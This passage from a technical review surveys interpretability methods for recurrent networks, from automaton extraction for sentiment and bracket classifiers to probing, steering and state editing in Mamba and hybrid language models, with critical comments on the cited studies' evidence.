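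da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, treat a string as a tree, so that a few rules can cover brackets of any depth. They tried two trained Transformers that classify strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. One rejected every non-empty string in their sample. For the other, the extracted grammar had two rules and described balanced brackets perfectly. However, the standard version of the method records every ill-formed string as rejected without running the model on it. When da Silva and Yovine ran the model on 12,001 such strings, it accepted 9,535.

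Those strings came from the algorithm's own search, so 79% is not an estimate of the model's overall error rate. The result still shows that a clean grammar can agree with a model on every well-formed string and be badly wrong about its behavior on other strings. An automaton that matches the model on real reviews could likewise disagree with it on unusual word sequences.

### Fidelity on natural text

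In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extracted weighted automata from two LSTMs. One sorts news titles into seven topics with 81% accuracy, and the other detects toxic comments with 90% accuracy. The researchers clustered the label probabilities that an LSTM outputs after each word, rather than its hidden states. The automaton's matrix for a word contains the estimated probabilities of moving between clusters, and its final vector contains each cluster's average label probabilities.

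Rare words are the main difficulty. The news titles contain 20,317 different words, and Wei and colleagues estimate that about half occur no more than twice. With 40 clusters, most rows in the matrices for these words have no data. Wei and colleagues fill each gap with the word's transitions from similar clusters, mixed with some probability of staying in place. They also give every word an extra chance of leaving the state unchanged, to preserve earlier context, and run the LSTM on altered texts to collect more transitions. The table shows how often each version chose the same label as the LSTM:

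| Version of the automaton | News topics | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Gaps filled with equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| Gaps filled from similar clusters | 80% | 91% |
| With an extra chance of staying in place | 82% | 92% |
| With altered texts added | 84% | 94% |

The extra chance of staying in the same state improves agreement on labels but makes the automaton's probabilities less like the LSTM's. Even the best version disagrees with the LSTM on about one news title in six, almost as often as the LSTM is wrong. Wei and colleagues don't report fidelity separately for the LSTM's errors, and they compare their automaton only with simpler ways of filling the gaps. A bag-of-words model would be a more useful baseline. On Yelp, such a model agrees with the GRU on at least 89.2% of reviews, so 94% agreement on another two-label task may not require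 much beyond counting words.

Clustering the outputs also removes information about pending modifiers. In the toy network, "good not" and "good the" both give a score of 0.9, so they fall into the same cluster, even though a following "bad" has opposite effects on them. The automaton can only average these effects. In a real network, "not" usually changes the output a little by itself, which may preserve part of the distinction.

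To explain the LSTM, Wei and colleagues measure how much each word changes the label probabilities in each cluster, then average over all clusters. The top words for sport include "players", "coach" and "basketball". The list is sensible, but the averaging reduces the automaton to one weight per word and label.

Changing the input gives better evidence. The LSTM classifies "Exercise helps her age swimmingly" as a health story with 98.9% probability, but replacing "exercise" with "sports" makes it a sports story with 92.7% probability. The two words have similar general-purpose embeddings but very different transition matrices. Replacing the most influential word in each title with a word chosen this way misled the LSTM in 34% of cases, or 44% with looser synonyms. Replacements chosen by general-purpose embeddings alone misled it in 17%. The matrices therefore capture something specific to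 the LSTM, even though the automaton's output often differs from the LSTM's.

### An automaton that forms during training

Training on some tasks produces a small automaton in the network, though a trained network doesn't have to contain one. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 units to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. The training data contained every sequence of up to ten symbols. After each pass through the data, they extracted an automaton by treating each distinct hidden state as a state of the automaton.

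At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a tree that was a lookup table, with a separate state for each training sequence, up to 2,047 in all. Once the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite and every transition led back to an existing state. At that point the network began to handle much longer sequences correctly, including some with 10,000 symbols.

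Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If two hidden states require the same outputs and one already produces them, moving the other closer to it reduces the error. Their theory predicts that two states merge only if they require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. Merging also requires enough data and small initial weights. States for short sequences may stay separate, so the final automaton can have more than the two states the task needs.

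If the same mechanism operates in sentiment classifiers, it could merge the states after "good the" and "the good", provided word position has no effect. It should not merge states with scores of 3 and 4, because some continuations would lead to different labels. This would leave a line of many distinct states, as in the networks with a line attractor.

### What recurrent networks can compute at finite precision

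A language is regular if a deterministic finite automaton can recognise it. Dave and colleagues cite theorems by William Merrill and others showing that plain recurrent networks and GRUs can recognise only regular languages at finite precision, while LSTMs can also count.

A hidden state with a fixed number of bits has a finite number of possible values, so the network is already a finite automaton. A GRU with 256 units of 32 bits each has at most $2^{8192}$ states. The tanh and the mixing of old and new content also keep every unit between −1 and 1, so counting without an upper limit would need ever finer steps between values.

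The LSTM's memory cell has no such range. With the forget and input gates close to 1, it can add about 1 at each relevant token. It could therefore check whether a string contains "good" more often than "bad", which no finite automaton can do for strings of every length. The theorem allows the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of the length. Strictly speaking, an LSTM with ordinary 32-bit numbers is also a finite automaton, but it can count to more than 16 million.

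These theorems limit what a network could compute with any weights, but they can't be used to determine which computation a trained classifier performs. The limits hardly matter for texts of limited length. A GRU can store whole-number scores from −1,000 to 1,000 as values between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.001, which 32-bit numbers distinguish easily. Every finite set of texts is also a regular language, so any labelling of the Yelp reviews is consistent with the theorems, whether the network counts words, reverses their sentiment after "not" or has memorised a list of phrases.

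They also don't predict which architecture will learn a task better. In the experiments by Dave and colleagues, GRUs did better than LSTMs on languages with several kinds of brackets, although LSTMs are more powerful in theory. The GRU is also slightly ahead on Yelp.

### When an automaton is too large to explain anything

If an explanation is meant to help an observer predict the network's output on related texts, a faithful automaton can fail because nobody can work with it. The 441-state automaton for JSON lists, for example, is useful for finding strings that the network gets wrong, but no one has a shorter description of what its states mean.

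The number of states can also be a misleading guide to how simple an automaton is. The news automaton has only 40 states, but each word has a matrix of 1,600 numbers, or about 32.5 million for the whole vocabulary. A GRU with 256 units and 128-number embeddings would have about 2.9 million weights for the same words, including the embeddings. The sentiment counter has 82 states but is easy to understand, only because we know from the formula, not from the list of states, that each state is a score and a flag.

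Increasing the number of clusters can test whether an extracted automaton is dividing up a continuous value. If fidelity keeps rising, and most words move neighbouring states by about the same amount, a running score describes the network better than a list of states. A line attractor should give this result. If fidelity levels off at a small number of clusters, the states are more likely to reflect real divisions in the network. The SNIPS networks would suit this test because their requests are short and they have few stable points, but none of the extraction studies described here used an intent classifier.

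## Applying the methods to recurrent language models

Recurrent language models are far larger than the classifiers described so far. The 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model that Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) study in *Beyond State Capacity* has 56 recurrent layers, each with a hidden state of 1,048,576 numbers. In total, it carries nearly 59 million numbers from token to token, compared with 256 for the GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is a state-space model, a recurrent architecture whose update is linear in the previous state once the layer's input is given. A single layer is therefore easier to analyse than a GRU, but a stack of layers is not linear, which brings back most of the difficulty.

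### One Mamba layer

At each token, a Mamba layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input and $y_t$ is what it reads from the state. The layer computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from $x_t$ at every token, much as a GRU computes its gates. The selection gate $\Delta_t$, which is always positive, controls both how much of the old state survives and how strongly the layer writes the new token:

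$$A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad B_t = \Delta_t\, b_t$$

Here $b_t$ is a linear function of the input, and $A$ holds negative numbers learned in training. Because these numbers are negative, the layer multiplies every number in its state by a factor between 0 and 1. For an entry of −1 in $A$, a gate of 0.01 gives a factor of 0.99 and a gate of 1.61 gives 0.2.

A GRU's gates also depend on the previous hidden state. Mamba's don't, so we can write the state as a sum with one term per token:

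$$h_T = \sum_{t} A_T A_{T-1} \cdots A_{t+1}\, B_t x_t$$

Each token's share of the state is an exact product of decay factors. (For GRUs, the similar sum that Sun and Lu used is only an approximation.) If a word adds 1 to an entry of the state and the next 100 factors are all 0.99, then 0.37 remains. If one of those factors is 0.2 instead, only 0.07 remains.

We could find where a model scales down its running score by printing the factor it applies at each token. If a Mamba classifier halved its score at "but", for example, the factor there would be about 0.5. The search for modifier words in GRUs could miss this effect. The sum of token contributions would not attribute the halving to "but" either, because it includes only what each token added.

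The sum also leaves out a word's effects in lower layers, as the toy network with the negation marker shows. We can treat this network as two layers. The lower one stores the marker $n$, and the upper one has the state $m$, a constant decay factor of 0.9 and the input $(1-2n_{t-1})\,v(x_t)$. On "good not bad", the three words' shares in the upper layer are 0.81, 0 and 1, the same scores that LRP gives. They add up to the correct 1.81, but "not" gets 0 because it flipped the sign of the input for "bad" before that input reached the upper layer.

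Several non-linear steps let a real Mamba do the same. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) describes the complete block. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the tokens just before it, and a function called SiLU multiplies each number by the logistic function of that number. After the recurrence, the block multiplies $y_t$ by another gate computed from the block's input. The next layer computes its own $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the result. Changing one word can therefore change the decay factors of all later tokens in every layer above the first.

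### Why a search at zero input says little

A Mamba layer has exactly one fixed point for any constant input, so we know the result of a fixed-point search in advance. Without input or bias terms, the fixed point is 0, because the layer only shrinks its state. The whole stack also has one fixed point, because a layer that keeps receiving the same input settles to its fixed point, and the layer above it then receives a constant input too. A Mamba model that reads the same token for long enough loses whatever its state held before, even if its weights are random.

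The search was useful for GRUs because its result depended on their training. It found a line in GRUs trained on sentiment and isolated points in those trained on intents. A Mamba layer could also keep a running score over a review, with a decay factor of 0.999, and a search with a loose threshold would then return slow points. But we can calculate that factor without a search, and it may not hold throughout real text because every token sets its own $\Delta_t$. The same layer might have a factor of 0.2 at every full stop, which would erase most of the score.

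*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that small changes to the input don't grow exponentially in the states of Mamba and Mamba-2. This is useful to know before we intervene on a state, because a small change made there should not grow exponentially either. The proof doesn't show what a particular model stores in its state.

### Methods carried over from transformers

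By the end of 2024, researchers had transferred several methods from transformers to Mamba. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Paulo and colleagues applied the tuned lens, which translates a model's internal activations into predictions of the next word, and steered models by adding vectors to their activations. Sharma and colleagues located facts, the first step towards editing them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used ablation to trace how information flows through the layers.

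LRP needed new rules for Mamba. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), an analysis found theoretical problems with applying LRP to Mamba's SiLU activation, its selective recurrence and the gate that follows the recurrence. LSTMs have a similar difficulty wherever a gate multiplies a signal.

Ali and colleagues rewrote the recurrence in a form that resembles attention. For one channel of a layer, it is

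$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = C_t^\top A_t \cdots A_{s+1} B_s$$

The numbers $\alpha_{t,s}$ can be plotted as a heatmap, although they may be negative and need not add up to 1. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) plots their absolute values for a Mamba model with a billion parameters and finds them concentrated on nearby tokens. As with attention on top of an LSTM, a high value identifies a position rather than a word, because lower layers have already mixed earlier words into $x_s$.

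Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, add up the sizes of such terms over all later outputs. In the notation used here, a token's Influence Score is

$$I_k = \sum_{j \ge k} \lVert C_j^\top A_j \cdots A_{k+1} B_k \rVert$$

Mabrok and Zafari calculated the token scores for a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and for two 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba models trained on different data. Six experiments varied the prompts and the sampling temperature. The scores come from the matrices that control the recurrent state, but they didn't change the state to check whether high-scoring tokens have more effect.

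The average score on reasoning prompts was 127 for the small model and 214 and 292 for the two large ones. Scores in the last third of the layers were 6 to 11 times as high as in the first third. However, the scores don't share a common scale across models or layers. Doubling everything a layer reads from its state and halving the weights that come next would double the layer's scores without changing the model's output.

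The sum also favours early tokens, because more outputs follow them. With a decay factor of 0.99 and everything else equal to 1, a token with 99 successors scores about 63 and the last token scores 1. The results do show higher scores for early tokens, but the abstract reports a strong recency bias. The abstract also reports that only one model ranks content words above function words, whereas the results show this for all three. The printed algorithm takes absolute values, so opposing contributions can't cancel, and it omits $\Delta_t$ from the strength with which the layer writes a token.

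### Activations between the layers

Many studies of Mamba examine the residual stream, the vector for each token that goes from layer to layer and to which every layer adds its output. This vector can contain information that a layer has read from its recurrent state, but it is not the state.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) asked whether Mamba and a transformer learn the same features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream halfway through Mamba-130m and used an existing one for the transformer Pythia-70m. They then ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and matched each of Mamba's 12,288 features with the Pythia feature that overlapped with it most. The overlap is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which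 at least one is active.

Nagaraj and colleagues report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a Pythia feature. But the best overlaps ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41, and they chose the threshold for alignment, 0.35, from this range. Even in the closest pair, both features were active on only 41% of the tokens where either was. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would overlap by 0.33, and each Mamba feature's best match was picked from 32,768 candidates. They give no figures for random pairs, though they suggest measuring them in future work.

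One Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, hyphens and capitalised fragments of foreign words, while the matching Pythia feature responded only to times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited recurrent state forces it to combine unrelated patterns. They didn't examine the state or intervene on it, and the mixing could also result from Mamba's dictionary being much smaller than Pythia's.

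Sunku Mohan and colleagues did intervene, changing vectors that they call hidden states. These vectors have 768 components, the width of Mamba-130M's residual stream, so they are probably layer outputs. The researchers looked for a bottleneck, a layer that limits the flow of information, and chose layer 20 because the entropy of parameter attributions spiked there. The spike by itself is odd evidence for a bottleneck, because higher entropy means that the attributions are more spread out, and the layer's effective rank was also the highest in the model. The ablation result is more convincing, since removing layer 20 changed the output about 800 times as much as removing layer 19 or 21.

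They then multiplied 435 of the 768 components by 5 and another 155 by 2, after tuning these choices on general text. Accuracy at finding a statement hidden in a longer text rose from 84% to 92%, and accuracy on a question-answering test rose from 66.7% to 76%. Other reported gains are inconsistent. The average improvement reported for Mamba is 23.32%, but the largest is only 17.5%. That largest gain is reported for an instruction-following benchmark, but another table gives 72.5% on it both with and without steering.

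In that table, scaling randomly chosen components lowered accuracy to 67%, and scaling those with the highest variance lowered it to 33.5%. The choice of components therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't show what information they carry. The intervention is also broad, amplifying more than three quarters of the layer.

### Reading concepts from the recurrent state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, examine whether the recurrent state itself contains concepts that the model could put into words. In one prompt, the model has to name the country north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. It may reach the answer, Canada, through the concept of Seattle, which the prompt never mentions.

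They read such concepts with a Jacobian lens. For 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, they calculated how a small change in a layer's state would affect the final layer's activations at the same and later tokens, then averaged the resulting matrices. Multiplying a state by the average matrix gives a vector that the model's output layer can convert into a ranking of words. The lens isn't trained on the concepts, so it can't learn the task as a probe can. However, averaging discards whatever depends on the particular text.

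They tested two versions each of Mamba-3 and one each of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, on six kinds of task with known intermediate concepts. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how highly the lens ranks the right concept in its best layer. These are five of the six tasks for Mamba-2:

| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both | Both, with the state's entries shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
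| Questions with an intermediate step | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The shuffled version has as many numbers as the real one, but they are in the wrong places. It does much worse on most tasks, so the improvement doesn't come merely from giving the lens more numbers. The difference is small for poetry.

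In the Space Needle example, Seattle ranked first in one layer's state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place. A recurrent state should store information this way, but this pattern doesn't appear for every prompt. When asked which month has emerald as its birthstone, the model answered correctly, and "May" became readable in the residual stream but never entered the state's top 100.

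Wang and Reid also edited the state. If $a$ and $b$ are the directions of the old and new concepts, scaled to length 1, their new method changes an activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + |x^\top a|\,(b - a)$$

The absolute value ensures that the edit always moves towards the new concept. The researchers compared this edit with an existing method that swaps the two concepts' coordinates, applying each method to the residual stream and the state together. When they tried to make Mamba-2 name a different member of a category, the new word entered the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials with the new edit and in 114 with the swap. The new edit also worked on the state alone. The two methods make changes of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't show which is more efficient.

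The directions were often sufficient to make a model name a concept, but rarely to make it use that concept in the next step of reasoning. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the answer should be "Isaac", but the models often output "Newton". In Mamba-3, editing only the state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 two-step questions, and editing both the state and the residual stream produced it in none.

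### Replacing what one token writes

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) intervenes on a smaller part of the state. In some recurrent layers, each token adds a matrix $k_t v_t^\top$ to the state, which later tokens can look up. Young trained a sparse autoencoder whose features have the same form as these matrices, so one feature can replace the matrix that one token added. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, which combines recurrent layers of this kind (Gated DeltaNet) with attention.

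At 4,851 positions, he replaced the token's contribution with the best-matching feature and compared the model's next-word probabilities with the originals. The replacement changed the probabilities less than deleting the contribution did in 92.4% of cases, and in 88.1% for Mamba-2-370M. Doing better than deletion is a low standard, however. At the median position in Qwen, deletion disturbed the output only 1.55 times as much as the replacement did, so the replacement still lost a large part of the original effect. In the layer tested in a larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method did no better than chance.

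Young also derived a formula for how adding a small matrix to the state changes a word's logit at a later token. It multiplies three quantities: the product of the forget gates in between, the matrix's match with what is looked up at the later token, and its match with the word's output vector. For eight features in Qwen, the formula had a median $R^2$ of 0.98 with the measured changes, so the exact decay factors can help predict effects on the final output as well as on a layer's own state. The formula failed for Mamba-2. The features are also unstable, since less than 1% recurred closely when Young retrained the autoencoder with a different seed.

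### How Mamba stores and retrieves facts

The most complete account of a computation in Mamba comes from an artificial task. Koren and colleagues trained models to read pairs such as "A 6 B 3" and output 6 when they later encounter "A". In the mechanism they propose, the convolution joins each value to the key before it, and the layer adds the pair to its state as a matrix:

$$h = v_6\, k_A^\top + v_3\, k_B^\top$$

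Multiplying this state by $k_A$ retrieves $v_6$ if the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular, but in a small state they can't all be perpendicular. If $k_A$ and $k_B$ have a dot product of 0.1, the result is $v_6 + 0.1\,v_3$. Retrieval still works if the sum of these errors stays small. Koren and colleagues show that the state must grow in proportion to the number of facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

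To find the mechanism, researchers removed parts of the model step by step until only the components needed for recall remained. They couldn't just look for the predicted weights, because rotated versions would give the same outputs. The trained state looked meaningless when plotted directly, but projecting it onto the vocabulary showed the table of keys and values.

The theory predicts how often simplified linear models of different sizes recall the right value. It fits the full Mamba, which has gates and other non-linear steps, only after being adjusted by a heuristic constant. Predicting how often a model succeeds is also easier than predicting which facts a particular model will get wrong.

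The state's limited size can't explain every failure. Yarden and colleagues told two Mamba-2 models which name to look up before showing them a phone book, so the models needed to store only one ten-digit number in a state with about a million entries per layer. The models still did badly on long phone books. Putting the word "target" before the correct entry more than doubled the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model.

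To find out where the information was lost, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes to predict the correct profession from each layer's state. The probes were more accurate, and succeeded in earlier layers, when the entry had the "target" flag. Each probe had about 21 million weights and only 12,000 training prompts, so its accuracy alone would be hard to interpret. The difference between flagged and unflagged texts is better evidence, because the probes were otherwise the same.

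They then intervened on the selection gates. When they copied $\Delta_t$ for the ten digits of the correct number from the flagged text into the unflagged one, accuracy rose almost to its level on the flagged text. The reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the gates at these digits by a suitable constant made the model almost perfect without any flag, and reducing them made it fail almost completely. These interventions change the state only indirectly. A larger $\Delta_t$ both writes more of the digit and erases more of the old state, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

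The models fail because the gates respond too late. A linear probe can reliably detect from a token's residual stream that the token belongs to the right entry after nearly ten layers without the flag, or one or two with it. In both cases, the gates take several more layers to reflect the difference, and by then the model has passed some of the layers that matter most for storing the number.

To handle negation, a recurrent network has to let earlier text change how it processes a later word. A GRU can do this within one layer, because its gates receive the previous hidden state. A Mamba layer's gates receive only the current input, so information about a distant "not" must reach the input of a higher layer before it can affect the gates there.

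### Models that mix recurrence and attention

Many recent models combine state-space layers with attention layers. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) compares hybrids that run the two in sequence with hybrids that run them in parallel. It reports that hybrids outperform pure state-space models on recall and attention-only models on long texts.

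Hybr models are harder to interpret because they carry information forward both in the recurrent state and in the vectors that their attention layers store for earlier tokens. If we remove a direction from the recurrent state and the output doesn't change, attention may have supplied the same information. Copying the whole recurrent state from one text to another also no longer guarantees that the model will continue as it would have on the first text.

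Attention may also influence a hybrid model's output more than recurrence does. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that steering the attention part had more effect than steering the recurrent part in both hybrids it tested. Wang and Reid included Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention. When they inserted a concept into its recurrent state, the model named it in 93 of 99 trials, compared with none when they inserted it into the residual stream. So a hybrid's recurrent state can strongly influence its output, although in these trials the prompt had already begun the model's answer. Their readings of Nemotron omit the vectors that its attention layers store, so not finding a concept in those readings doesn't establish that the model lacks it.

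### Software for Mamba

Nagaraj and colleagues mention MambaLens as a dedicated interpretability tool for Mamba. To study recurrence, a user needs tools that expose the state and the gates at each token as well as the residual stream. Fast implementations of Mamba process many tokens in parallel, so a user may have to change the code to get these values. Mabrok and Zafari wrapped each layer in a module that captures the layer's input and recalculates the matrices from it.

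Recurrent models also have fewer ready-made feature dictionaries than transformers. Nagaraj and colleagues could download one for Pythia from the SAELens library but found no robust public one for the middle layers of Mamba. Koren, Yarden, Sunku Mohan and their respective colleagues have released code for their experiments, as has Young.

Young warns that Qwen3.5's recurrent layers overwrite their stored state as they run, so a second run that reuses this state would start from the wrong values. He therefore copies the state before each condition of an intervention experiment. Comparing an unedited run with an otherwise identical run with an edit of size zero would reveal this kind of error.

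### Which steps researchers have repeated

Researchers now have word scores, probes and interventions for recurrent language models, and some interventions change the recurrent state itself. The phone-book study also compares successful retrievals with failed ones, just as an analysis of a classifier should compare its correct predictions with its errors. Koren and colleagues come closest to describing a full mechanism, but their task has exact rules and they mostly study a simplified layer.

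These studies also do not test whether a Mamba model keeps a running sentiment score or how it processes "not bad". None of them replaces a language model with a simpler one and measures how often the two agree on ordinary text, and none checks whether training the same language model a second time produces the same mechanism.

A small two-layer Mamba classifier trained on Yelp reviews would be a practical place to start. We could print every decay factor and see whether the upper layer keeps the effect of "delicious" until the end of the review. We could then take the lower layer's output at "bad" in "not bad" and substitute it for the output at "bad" in "the bad", first only in the calculation of the upper layer's gates and then only in the signal that the upper layer writes. This would show whether the classifier handles "not" by changing how much of "bad" it stores or the sign of what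 it stores.
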